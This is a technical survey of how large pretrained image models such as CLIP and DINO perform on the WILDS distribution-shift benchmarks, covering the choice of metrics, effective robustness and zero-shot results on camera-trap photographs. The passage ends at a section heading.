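# How large pretrained models perform on in-the-wild distribution shift benchmarks

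## The benchmarks, the models and the measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a wildlife agency might train a classifier on photographs from its existing cameras, then use it on photographs from new cameras in another forest. A laboratory might run software on tissue slides from a hospital whose slides the developers never saw. Test images from the same sources as the training set are *in-distribution* (ID), and those from other sources are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Models usually do worse on OOD images, and a developer who tests only on ID images will not discover the drop in performance until the model is in use.

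Since about 2021, many practitioners have started from a large model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. This pretraining data is far more varied than any single task's training set, so there is reason to hope that the model's accuracy will drop less on images from a new camera or country. Whether it does depends on the kind of image, on what happens to the model after pretraining, and quite heavily on how one computes the score.

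### The WILDS image datasets

Much of the evidence comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets in which the shift arises from the way people actually gather and use the data. Many earlier benchmarks created their shifts artificially, for example by adding noise to photographs or by training on cartoons and testing on photos, and robustness to such shifts does not necessarily carry over to real ones. Each WILDS dataset labels its examples by *domain*, meaning the source of the data, such as a particular camera or hospital. Six of the datasets contain images, and the rest contain text, computer code or molecules.

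WILDS includes only datasets on which standard models perform substantially worse under the shift. Koh and colleagues also examined other real shifts, including driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews from new users, but left them out because they found no large drop in performance. WILDS is therefore a set of hard cases, and its results don't show how often real shifts harm performance.

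**iWildCam** contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that ecologists fix in place to monitor animals. The task is to name the species in each photograph. One of the 182 classes is "empty", which accounts for about a third of the photographs. Each camera is a domain, and Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random to training, validation and test. The ID test photographs come from the training cameras but were taken on different days from the training photographs.

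A fixed camera photographs the same place and the same few kinds of animals for months. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of the cameras had fewer than five classes each, and none had more than 24. A model can therefore score well on familiar cameras partly by learning which animals appear against which background, which doesn't help at a new site. Some labels are also wrong, because some ecologists assign the same species to every frame in a burst, including frames taken after the animal has left.

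**FMoW**, short for Functional Map of the World, contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as hospitals, shopping malls and road bridges. The training images were taken before 2013 and the test images in 2016 or later. Each image is also labeled with one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania), and the main score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

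Later papers sometimes misdescribe this design. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the ID and OOD images as differing in continent as well as time, but all five regions appear in every split. Papers also give two different figures for the dataset's size. The overview in Koh and colleagues gives 523,846, the number of colour images in the underlying collection. The labelled splits total 141,696 images, the figure given in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which added unlabelled images and left the labelled splits unchanged.

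**Camelyon17** consists of 96×96-pixel patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the central part of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches in each split do, so random guessing scores 50%. Hospitals stain their tissue differently, and colour is thought to be the main difference between their patches. For the test set, Koh and colleagues chose the hospital whose patches looked most unlike the others.

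| Dataset | Training | ID validation | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 129,809 images, 243 cameras | 7,314 | 8,154 | 14,961 images, 32 cameras | 42,791 images, 48 cameras |
| FMoW | 76,863 images, before 2013 | 11,483 | 11,327 | 19,915 images, 2013 to 2015 | 22,108 images, 2016 onward |
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 33,560 | none | 34,904 patches, 1 hospital | 85,054 patches, 1 hospital |

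Two more image datasets appear less often in work on pretrained models. **RxRx1** contains fluorescence microscope images of human cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Its domains are 51 runs of the same experiment (33 for training, 4 for validation, 14 for testing), which differ slightly in temperature, humidity and reagent concentration. **PovertyMap** pairs satellite images of 19,669 African villages with an index of household wealth, and tests on countries absent from training. The task is to predict a number, so there are no class names for an image-text model to match, and the images have eight channels instead of the usual three.

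### Contrastive pretraining and zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector is close to its caption's. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which they found by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases.

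The first attempt at CLIP trained a network to write out the caption of each image. It took three times as long as a cruder model, which predicted only the set of words in the caption, to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing word prediction with the easier problem of matching whole captions to images made training another four times as efficient. The term "contrastive" refers to this matching.

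One training step works as follows. Take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). Compute a vector $u_i$ for each image and $v_i$ for each caption, and scale them all to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how closely image $i$ and caption $j$ point in the same direction. This gives a grid of $N \times N$ similarities, of which only the $N$ on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The loss is

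$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].
$$

The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with $N$ captions as the options. The second does the same for each caption, with $N$ images as the options. The loss falls as true pairs become more similar and false pairs become less similar.

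The factor $s$ is learned, and it sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It starts at about 14, where a caption with a similarity 0.1 higher than another's is roughly four times as probable. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, where the same difference makes the caption about 22,000 times as probable.

Nothing in this loss mentions species, land uses or tumours. It does yield a classifier for any of them, because a class name is also a piece of text. *Zero-shot classification* means choosing the class whose written description is closest to the image, with no training on the task. One writes a description of each class, runs the descriptions through the text encoder to get a vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and assigns image $x$ to the class

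$$
\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; u(x)\cdot w_c .
$$

The wording of the text prompts affects zero-shot accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with ImageNet's separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and captions on the web are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. For satellite images they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}." Averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points on ImageNet without extra computation per image, since the averaged vectors need computing only once. Because a zero-shot score depends on the templates as well as the model, two papers can report different figures for the same CLIP model on the same test set.

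CLIP comes in several sizes. ViT-B/16 is a "base" Vision Transformer that divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide. ViT-L/14 is a larger model that uses smaller squares, and ViT-L/14@336px is the same model with one more round of pretraining on higher-resolution images. Radford and colleagues found that ViT-L/14@336px performed best.

### Training on the task's own labels

Where labelled images exist, most people will want to use them. The two basic ways of doing so differ in which parameters may change. Write the classifier as

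$$
f(x) = W^{\top} g(x; V),
$$

where $g$ is the image encoder with parameters $V$, and $W$ is the *head*, the last linear layer, which turns image features into one score per class. Both procedures minimise the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, over the labelled training images.

*Linear probing* keeps $V$ frozen at its pretrained value and changes only $W$, while *full fine-tuning* changes both. A linear probe can only re-weight the features that pretraining produced, whereas full fine-tuning can create new ones. Full fine-tuning therefore generally gives higher accuracy on the task, but it can also overwrite features that don't help on the training images. Radford and colleagues compared models with linear probes because full fine-tuning can hide what pretraining failed to learn. They also wanted to limit computation,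 since testing 66 models on 27 datasets already required 1,782 evaluations.

Zero-shot classification fits the same equation. The class vectors $w_c$, stacked side by side, form a head $W$ that comes from text rather than labelled images. This head is a natural starting point for full fine-tuning, and Goyal and colleagues initialize their fine-tuned baselines with it instead of random weights.

A zero-shot model has had no training on the task, so no test set is strictly in-distribution for it. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) therefore avoid the terms ID and OOD and write of "reference" and "shifted" data. Most other papers keep ID and OOD, but for a zero-shot model these labels only identify which test set a score comes from.

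### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of images a model gets right, is a poor measure when one class dominates. If 90 of 100 camera-trap photographs are empty, 5 show deer and 5 show jaguars, a program that labels every photograph "empty" is 90% accurate but detects none of the animals.

The F1 score of a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of images assigned to the class that belong there, and recall $R$ is the share of images belonging to the class that the model found. *Macro F1* is the unweighted average of these scores over the classes. The program that always answers "empty" has precision 0.9 and recall 1 for the class "empty", so its F1 for that class is about 0.95. It scores 0 for deer and jaguar, so its macro F1 is about 0.32.

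Now take a second model that finds all ten animals but mistakes five empty frames for deer and five for jaguars. Its accuracy is also 90%. Its macro F1 is 0.76, and any ecologist would prefer it. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for iWildCam on these grounds, because the species most worth monitoring tend to be the rare ones. (They print it multiplied by 100, so that 31.0 means 0.31.)

Macro F1 is noisy because a species with a single test photograph counts as much as the thousands of empty frames, so one prediction can shift the score by half a point or more. It also averages only over the classes present in a split, so ID and OOD scores cover somewhat different lists of species. Macro F1 and accuracy can rank the same two evaluation sets in opposite orders. In the first baselines, macro F1 was higher on the OOD validation cameras than on the OOD test cameras (37.4 against 31.0), but accuracy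 was lower (62.7% against 71.6%).

Papers that use FMoW often report average accuracy on ID images beside worst-region accuracy on OOD images, as Wortsman and colleagues do. The gap between these numbers includes differences between regions as well as the drop in average accuracy, but readers naturally take all of it as the damage from the shift. In the baseline of Koh and colleagues, the two numbers are 59.7% and 32.3%, a gap of 27.4 points. Average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points, to 53.0%. The other 20.7 points are the gap between the average and the worst region on the later images.

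The worst-region accuracies, 58.3% on images from before 2013 and 32.3% on images from 2016 onward, are for different regions. On the earlier images, the model did worst in Europe and Asia, at 58% to 59%, while Africa was near the top with 69.1%. On the later images, Africa came last and every other region stayed above 55%. For this baseline, the main FMoW score is therefore the accuracy on recent images of Africa.

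This may be partly because the mix of buildings differs there, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 onward and kept its size constant, worst-region accuracy on the same test set rose to 48.6%, so the later images are not simply harder.

Mixing average and worst-region accuracy distorts the size of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy more than the trend across models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots ID against OOD accuracy for FMoW under all four combinations of the two measures, and fine-tuned pretrained models follow the same trend in each. A raw gap also widens when a model's ID accuracy rises and its OOD accuracy stays the same, which is why many papers report *effective robustness*, or how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds that of models trained only on the task's data with the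 same ID accuracy.

### The first baselines

Koh and colleagues published their scores before CLIP was released, using networks that were standard at the time. The networks for iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1 were pretrained on ImageNet, which is about 300 times smaller than CLIP's training set. The Camelyon17 network was trained from scratch. The ID figures below come from held-out images from the training domains. Camelyon17 has no ID test set, so its ID figure comes from the ID validation set.

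| Dataset | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | 58.3% | 32.3% |
| FMoW | average accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | accuracy | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| PovertyMap | lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.57 | 0.45 |

On iWildCam, plain accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, while macro F1 fell by 16 points. Performance at the new cameras dropped mostly on the less common animals. The Camelyon17 figure is uncertain because ten runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on the test hospital. A gain of two or three points there means little unless it comes from many runs.

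Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods for handling shifts. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the statistics of the image features, IRM penalises features for which the best head differs between domains, and Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. None helped much on the image datasets. CORAL scored 32.8 on iWildCam, slightly above ordinary training, but almost 11 points below it on Camelyon17, and IRM halved the iWildCam score.

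Careful ordinary training did about as well as special methods. Irie and colleagues kept the same network for FMoW and raised worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 34.8% by changing the batch size, the learning rate and how often they checked the validation score. A method built specifically for domain shift reached 34.6%. When Sagawa and colleagues randomly distorted the training images, including their colours, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 70.8% to 82.0%. Some of the apparent progress since 2020 over the first baselines could therefore come from better tuning.

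Scores also depend on the validation set. WILDS provides OOD validation images, which Koh and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Using ID validation images instead lowered their Camelyon17 score from 70.3% to 65.8% and changed their iWildCam and FMoW scores by about one point. Goyal and colleagues, like others who fine-tune CLIP, select on ID validation data, which is the stricter test, so their results are not quite comparable with the original baselines.

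To estimate how much room for improvement was left, Sagawa and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on a much larger labelled set, which included true labels for images that their other methods had to treat as unlabelled. For iWildCam, the additional images came from 3,215 further cameras, and OOD macro F1 reached 44.0, compared with 32.2 for their best method without those labels. For FMoW, the additional images came from the test years themselves, and worst-region accuracy reached 58.7%, compared with 37.8% for their best method without the labels.

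## Whether pretraining changes the link between ID and OOD accuracy

Models that start from pretrained weights usually classify both ID and OOD images more accurately than models trained from scratch. Higher OOD accuracy therefore doesn't show that pretraining helps with the shift itself, since pretraining may just produce a better classifier, and better classifiers tend to score higher on both test sets. Separating the two effects requires comparing the pretrained model's OOD accuracy with the OOD accuracy expected of a model trained from scratch that has the same ID accuracy.

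### A line through many models

*Accuracy on the Line* estimates the link between ID and OOD accuracy from about 3,000 trained models, 1,250 of them on iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17. The models range from random forests on raw pixels to large convolutional networks. The procedure for every dataset is to train many different models on the ID training set, score each on the ID and OOD test sets, plot one point per model, and fit a straight line.

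Both axes use the probit scale, which places an accuracy $a$ at $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% lies at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2, so a step from 97% to 98% is longer than a step from 50% to 51%. The points lie closer to a straight line on this scale than on ordinary axes. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD scores that the line accounts for.

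| Dataset and models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| FMoW, 162 models | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, 66 models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, 63 models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17, trained from scratch | 0.40 |
| Camelyon17, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Camelyon17, trained with colour changes that mimic other hospitals | 0.77 |

On FMoW, models' ID and OOD accuracies fall very close to a line. A network trained on 1,000 satellite images lies on the same line as one trained on 50,000, but with lower accuracy on both. Changing the architecture or the length of training also moves models along the line rather than off it. Older theory limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, but it doesn't predict a linear relationship.

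The iWildCam fits are looser, partly because macro F1 is noisy. They also depend on the ID test set. In the first release of the dataset, photographs from a single burst could end up in both the training set and the ID test set, and scores on such near-copies do little to predict performance elsewhere. On that version, the fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical band, with similar, high ID scores and widely differing OOD scores.

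On Camelyon17, the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is weak. Models with 95% ID accuracy range from about 50% (chance) to about 95% OOD. Averaging each model over ten random seeds still gives an $R^2$ of only 0.39, so randomness in training doesn't explain the spread. One possible cause is that all the test patches come from just ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. In a simulation with ordinary photographs, test sets made from a few distinct images and many distorted copies of them also produced a poor linear fit. ID accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for Camelyon17, and "robustness beyond the line" is not well defined there.

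### Effective robustness

Where a line does fit, it supplies the expected score. Write the fitted line, converted back to ordinary accuracies, as $\beta(a) = \Phi(m\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + b)$, with slope $m$ and intercept $b$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$
\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).
$$

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the intercept is zero. A model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 on the probit scale. The line predicts an OOD probit of $0.7 \times 1.28 = 0.90$, which converts back to 81.5% accuracy. If the model reaches 85% on the OOD test, its effective robustness is 3.5 points.

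A model can have a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy without having higher effective robustness. On the same line, a model with 99% ID accuracy should reach 94.8% OOD accuracy. Its gap is 4.2 points, half that of an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy, but its effective robustness is zero.

Effective robustness can also mislead. If half of the 99% model's answers on a two-class task are replaced with coin flips, its ID accuracy falls to 74.5% and its OOD accuracy to 72.4%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 67.8% for a model with 74.5% ID accuracy, so the altered model has gained 4.6 points of effective robustness while getting worse on both tests. The measure is useful for working out why a model does well on new data, but it is a poor way to choose a model.

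*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness and measured it for a large collection of ImageNet classifiers. Most methods designed to increase robustness gave no effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, but some models trained on extra data also had no effective robustness.

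### Why a line appears, and how pretraining can break it

*Accuracy on the Line* also contains a simple model in which the line can be derived. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean and the spread to

$$
\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,
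$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed positive numbers ($\beta$ is now a number, not the fitted line) and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$. Its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^{\top}\mu / \lVert\theta\rVert\sigma)$, and putting in the shifted mean and spread gives

$$
\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.
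$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights point in the direction of the shift. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, this term is almost always tiny, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The theorem makes this exact: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the second term is no larger in size than

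$$
\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.
$$

With 100,000 dimensions, the product $\theta^{\top}\Delta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ stays below 0.009 in size at least 95% of the time.

The result requires $\theta$ and $\Delta$ to be independent. This holds for a model trained only on ID data, because those data contain no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining data, however, might include examples of the kind of change found in the OOD test. The weights can then align with $\Delta$, which makes the second term positive and puts the model above the line. In a simulation, adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution similar to the shifted one raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy.

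The theoretical model assumes normal distributions and linear classifiers, which do not describe satellite images, but one of its predictions can be tested on real photographs. The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy should break down if the shift adds noise whose covariance differs from that of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the noise was the same in every direction and 0.93 when its covariance matched that of the images.

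### Camera traps and satellite images

On FMoW, ImageNet pretraining raises both ID and OOD accuracy, but the fine-tuned models stay on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, they follow a different line. *Accuracy on the Line* conjectures that this is because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, while iWildCam's training cameras show only a few. Pretraining may therefore teach the network to ignore viewpoint, which is much of what changes at a new camera. This would help little on FMoW, where the satellite images are always taken from above.

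This is plausible and fits the theorem, but the paper doesn't test it. Two other results make the iWildCam difference harder to interpret. The line for models trained from scratch, which is the baseline for measuring the benefit, is the one that fits poorly. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, can also move a model off the line, so the pretraining data isn't the only factor. Fine-tuned models with some weight decay tended to lie above those with none, although the best models on both tests used none.

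Pretraining can be useful even when models stay on the line, because a gain in OOD accuracy helps in practice whether or not ID accuracy predicts it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares four architectures with and without pretrained weights. With pretraining, the average score rose from 50.1 to 66.5 on iWildCam, from 25.3 to 47.8 on FMoW and from 77.7 to 86.7 on Camelyon17. The largest gain, 22.5 points, came on FMoW, where ImageNet pretraining had given no effective robustness.

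### Where CLIP falls

CLIP can be plotted twice, as a zero-shot model and after fine-tuning. These are the scores of Wortsman and colleagues for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px:

| | FMoW, ID accuracy | FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy | iWildCam, ID macro F1 | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.0 | 23.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.3 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 39.9 |

Zero-shot CLIP sits near the bottom left of both plots, close to the diagonal where ID and OOD scores are equal, roughly as expected of a model trained on neither the old cameras nor the new ones. Fine-tuning raises both scores, but it raises ID scores much more, so the model ends up well below the diagonal. On iWildCam, the OOD score more than doubles while the gap grows from zero to 12 points. Averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models raises OOD scores further. The smaller ViT-B/16 behaves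 the same way, with low zero-shot scores on both datasets and large gains from fine-tuning (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026).

A small gap between ID and OOD accuracy means little when accuracy is low, and CLIP's features don't seem especially robust on satellite images either. In *Accuracy on the Line*, linear probes on CLIP lie above the line on CIFAR-10 but close to it on FMoW. According to the paper, this is probably because captioned web images show the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 far more often than satellite views.

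### The choice of ID test set

Effective robustness compares models at equal ID accuracy, which assumes that the ID test measures the same thing for all of them. This assumption is doubtful for zero-shot CLIP, since no test set is strictly in-distribution for it.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ID test can change which models appear more robust. They trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP-style models on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and tested all of them on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs in the ImageNet classes. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test was held-out YFCC images. This happened because each group scored lower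 on an ID test from the other group's data, and a lower ID score lowers the OOD score that the line predicts.

Their remedy is to use both ID tests at once. Instead of a line, they fit a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from accuracy on ImageNet ($x$) and accuracy on images from the other training set ($y$):

$$
\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big).
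$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ stretches the scale much as the probit does, and expit is its inverse. The apparent advantage of the CLIP-style models nearly disappeared. Averaged over four OOD test sets, the effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another set of captioned web images, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicted far better than the line, with $R^2$ rising from 0.22 to 0.98 in the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

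The LAION models' scores on the OOD tests stayed the same, but the explanation for them changed. The models do about as well on unusual images as their accuracy on web images predicts, so there is no further robustness for contrastive training to explain.

The implications for WILDS are less clear. Shi and colleagues tested shifts from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their method requires every model's training data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP. The method also assumes that the two ID test sets are more similar to each other than either is to the OOD test set. That is reasonable for ImageNet and Flickr photographs, but not for web photographs and satellite images, which differ much more than satellite images from 2012 and 2016 do. Shi and colleagues also note that the OOD images may not be new to a model pretrained on much of the web, a problem that their plane does not solve.

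### Which failures pretraining can fix

So far, the evidence is that pretraining moves models off the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy for some shifts and not for others. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) proposed that pretraining helps when the new images contain something the training set lacked, but not when the model learned a misleading pattern from the training set.

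The reasoning starts from logistic regression. Suppose that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$ of all possible directions. Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so it can change the weights only within $W$. Starting from $w_{\mathrm{init}}$, training therefore ends at

$$
\hat{w} = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}},
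$$

where $w^{*}$ depends only on the training data and the last term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. On inputs that lie within $W$, the starting point makes no difference. It matters only for inputs that leave the subspace, and pretraining is a way of choosing the starting point.

If a classifier of cats and dogs is trained only on daytime photographs, the training data don't determine how it classifies photographs taken at night, and pretraining can help it classify those sensibly. But if 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will learn to use the setting however it was initialized, because the setting helps predict the label.

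Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four shifts from ImageNet to test whether the rule for logistic regression also holds for deep networks. Two introduced something new at test time (an unfamiliar tint or upside-down images). The other two changed only how often familiar things occurred or which tint went with which class. Fine-tuned pretrained models, including CLIP, had substantial effective robustness on the first two shifts and almost none on the other two.

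Increasing scale did not remove the limit. On ImageNet-V2, which looks much like ImageNet, the best of 55 pretrained models had an effective robustness of 1.80 points, measured against 78 models trained from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Pretraining helped little even on the ImageNet-V2 images that looked least like ImageNet, perhaps because those images are harder. Pretraining seems to help only when the test data are novel, but novelty alone isn't enough.

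FMoW involves both kinds of failure because its test images come from later years than its training images and some regions are underrepresented in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and found some effective robustness over ResNet-50s trained from scratch. This differs from the result for ImageNet pretraining in *Accuracy on the Line*, but the pretraining data and the set of baseline models also differ. Retraining only the head on data balanced across regions also gave some effective robustness, and combining this with pretraining gave the most. Pretraining and rebalancing corrected errors on largely different images, as one would expect if pretraining helped with the new years and rebalancing helped with the underrepresented regions.

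The same reasoning suggests replacing a misleading dataset with a small one designed to avoid the problem. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on it to recognise blond hair had very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning the same model instead on 64 images, half of them edited copies with only the hair colour changed, gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. All 64 images showed women, and the model generalised to men mostly because of its pretraining.

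An iWildCam model faces both problems at a new site. On this account, pretraining should help with the unfamiliar scene but not with the model's reliance on backgrounds to identify animals.

### Image-only and image-text pretraining

CLIP's robustness might come from its captions or just from the variety of its images. One way to find out is to test models pretrained on images alone. DINO, for example, trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on different views of the same image, without text or labels.

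In *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning*, Bao and Karaletsos (2023) fine-tuned three pretrained models on WILDS. For iWildCam, they report plain accuracy, not macro F1.

| Model | Pretraining data | iWildCam, OOD accuracy | FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet, images only | 75.7 | 35.0 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags | 77.5 | 39.8 |
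| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captioned web images | 81.5 | 46.6 |

CLIP is well ahead, but its image encoder is more than ten times the size of DINO's, and the pretraining sets have little in common. Without ID scores, one can't tell how much of the lead is effective robustness. The smaller differences may not mean much either. Earlier papers reported 78.3% on iWildCam and 49.9% on FMoW for fine-tuned CLIP models, each about three points from the result here, and Bao and Karaletsos attribute these gaps to training details.

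More recent image-only models no longer trail image-text models in robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) compares linear probes on two image-only models, DINOv3 (7 billion parameters) and its predecessor DINOv2, and one image-text model, EVA-CLIP (18 billion parameters). Their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, at 88.4% for DINOv3, 87.3% for DINOv2 and 87.9% for EVA-CLIP. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, DINOv3 reached 79.0%, DINOv2 66.4% and EVA-CLIP 71.9%. Because their ID accuracies are so similar, most of the spread on ObjectNet is a difference in robustness, and DINOv3 is the most robust of the three.

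ObjectNet is still a test of everyday photographs, so it doesn't settle the question for WILDS. That would require fine-tuning image-only and image-text models of the same size, pretrained on the same images, and reporting both ID and OOD scores, which none of these comparisons does.

On tissue slides, what the pretraining images show seems to matter more than whether they come with text. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tests tumour detectors trained on Camelyon16, an earlier collection of lymph-node slides, on slides from Camelyon17. This task differs from the patch classification in WILDS. DINOv3 did much worse than both UNI, which was pretrained on pathology images without text, and CONCH, which was pretrained on pathology images with captions.

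## Zero-shot CLIP on camera-trap photographs

The cheapest way to use CLIP on a new set of camera traps would be to give it a list of species names and no labelled photographs at all. On iWildCam this works badly. Goyal and colleagues tested the smaller ViT-B/16, and Wortsman and colleagues tested ViT-L/14@336px:

| Zero-shot model | ImageNet, accuracy | iWildCam, ID macro F1 | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 |
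|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 | 15.1 | 15.5 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and iWildCam has 182, so the number of classes can't explain the contrast. Several hundred of the ImageNet classes are animals, so CLIP doesn't fail on animals in general either. It even recognizes many drawings. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, ViT-B/16 correctly named 48.2% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch.

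### Macro F1 and accuracy

Some of the contrast comes from the measure. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs of every class. In iWildCam, some species appear in thousands of photographs and others in only a handful, and a zero-shot model has no information about which species are common. Suppose a species appears in 20 of the 42,791 photographs in the OOD test set, and the model identifies all 20 but also gives the same label to 1% of the other photographs, making 428 mistakes. Its precision for that species is 4.5% and its F1 score is 0.09, despite perfect recall. A head trained on labelled photographs can learn that the species is rare and predict it less often.

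A macro F1 of 15 is still far better than chance. Labelling every photograph "empty" would score well under 1.

Zero-shot CLIP's plain accuracy is also low. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) randomly picked 91 of iWildCam's 181 animal classes and left out "empty". CLIP correctly named 7.6% of the remaining ID photographs and 14.7% of the OOD ones. Random guessing among 91 classes would be right about 1% of the time.

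### Why the scores do not fall at new cameras

Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on photographs from either the ID or the OOD cameras, so any difference between its two scores comes from the photographs themselves, such as which species they show and how clearly. For ViT-B/16, the OOD photographs are slightly easier. In the accuracy test by Noda and colleagues, the OOD score is almost twice the ID score.

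The small gap is therefore not useful robustness, because an ecologist with new cameras cares about the OOD score itself. A linear probe on the same ViT-B/16 scores 13.4 points lower on the OOD cameras than on the ID cameras, but its OOD score of 31.1 is still nearly three times the zero-shot score.

### A second test with fewer species

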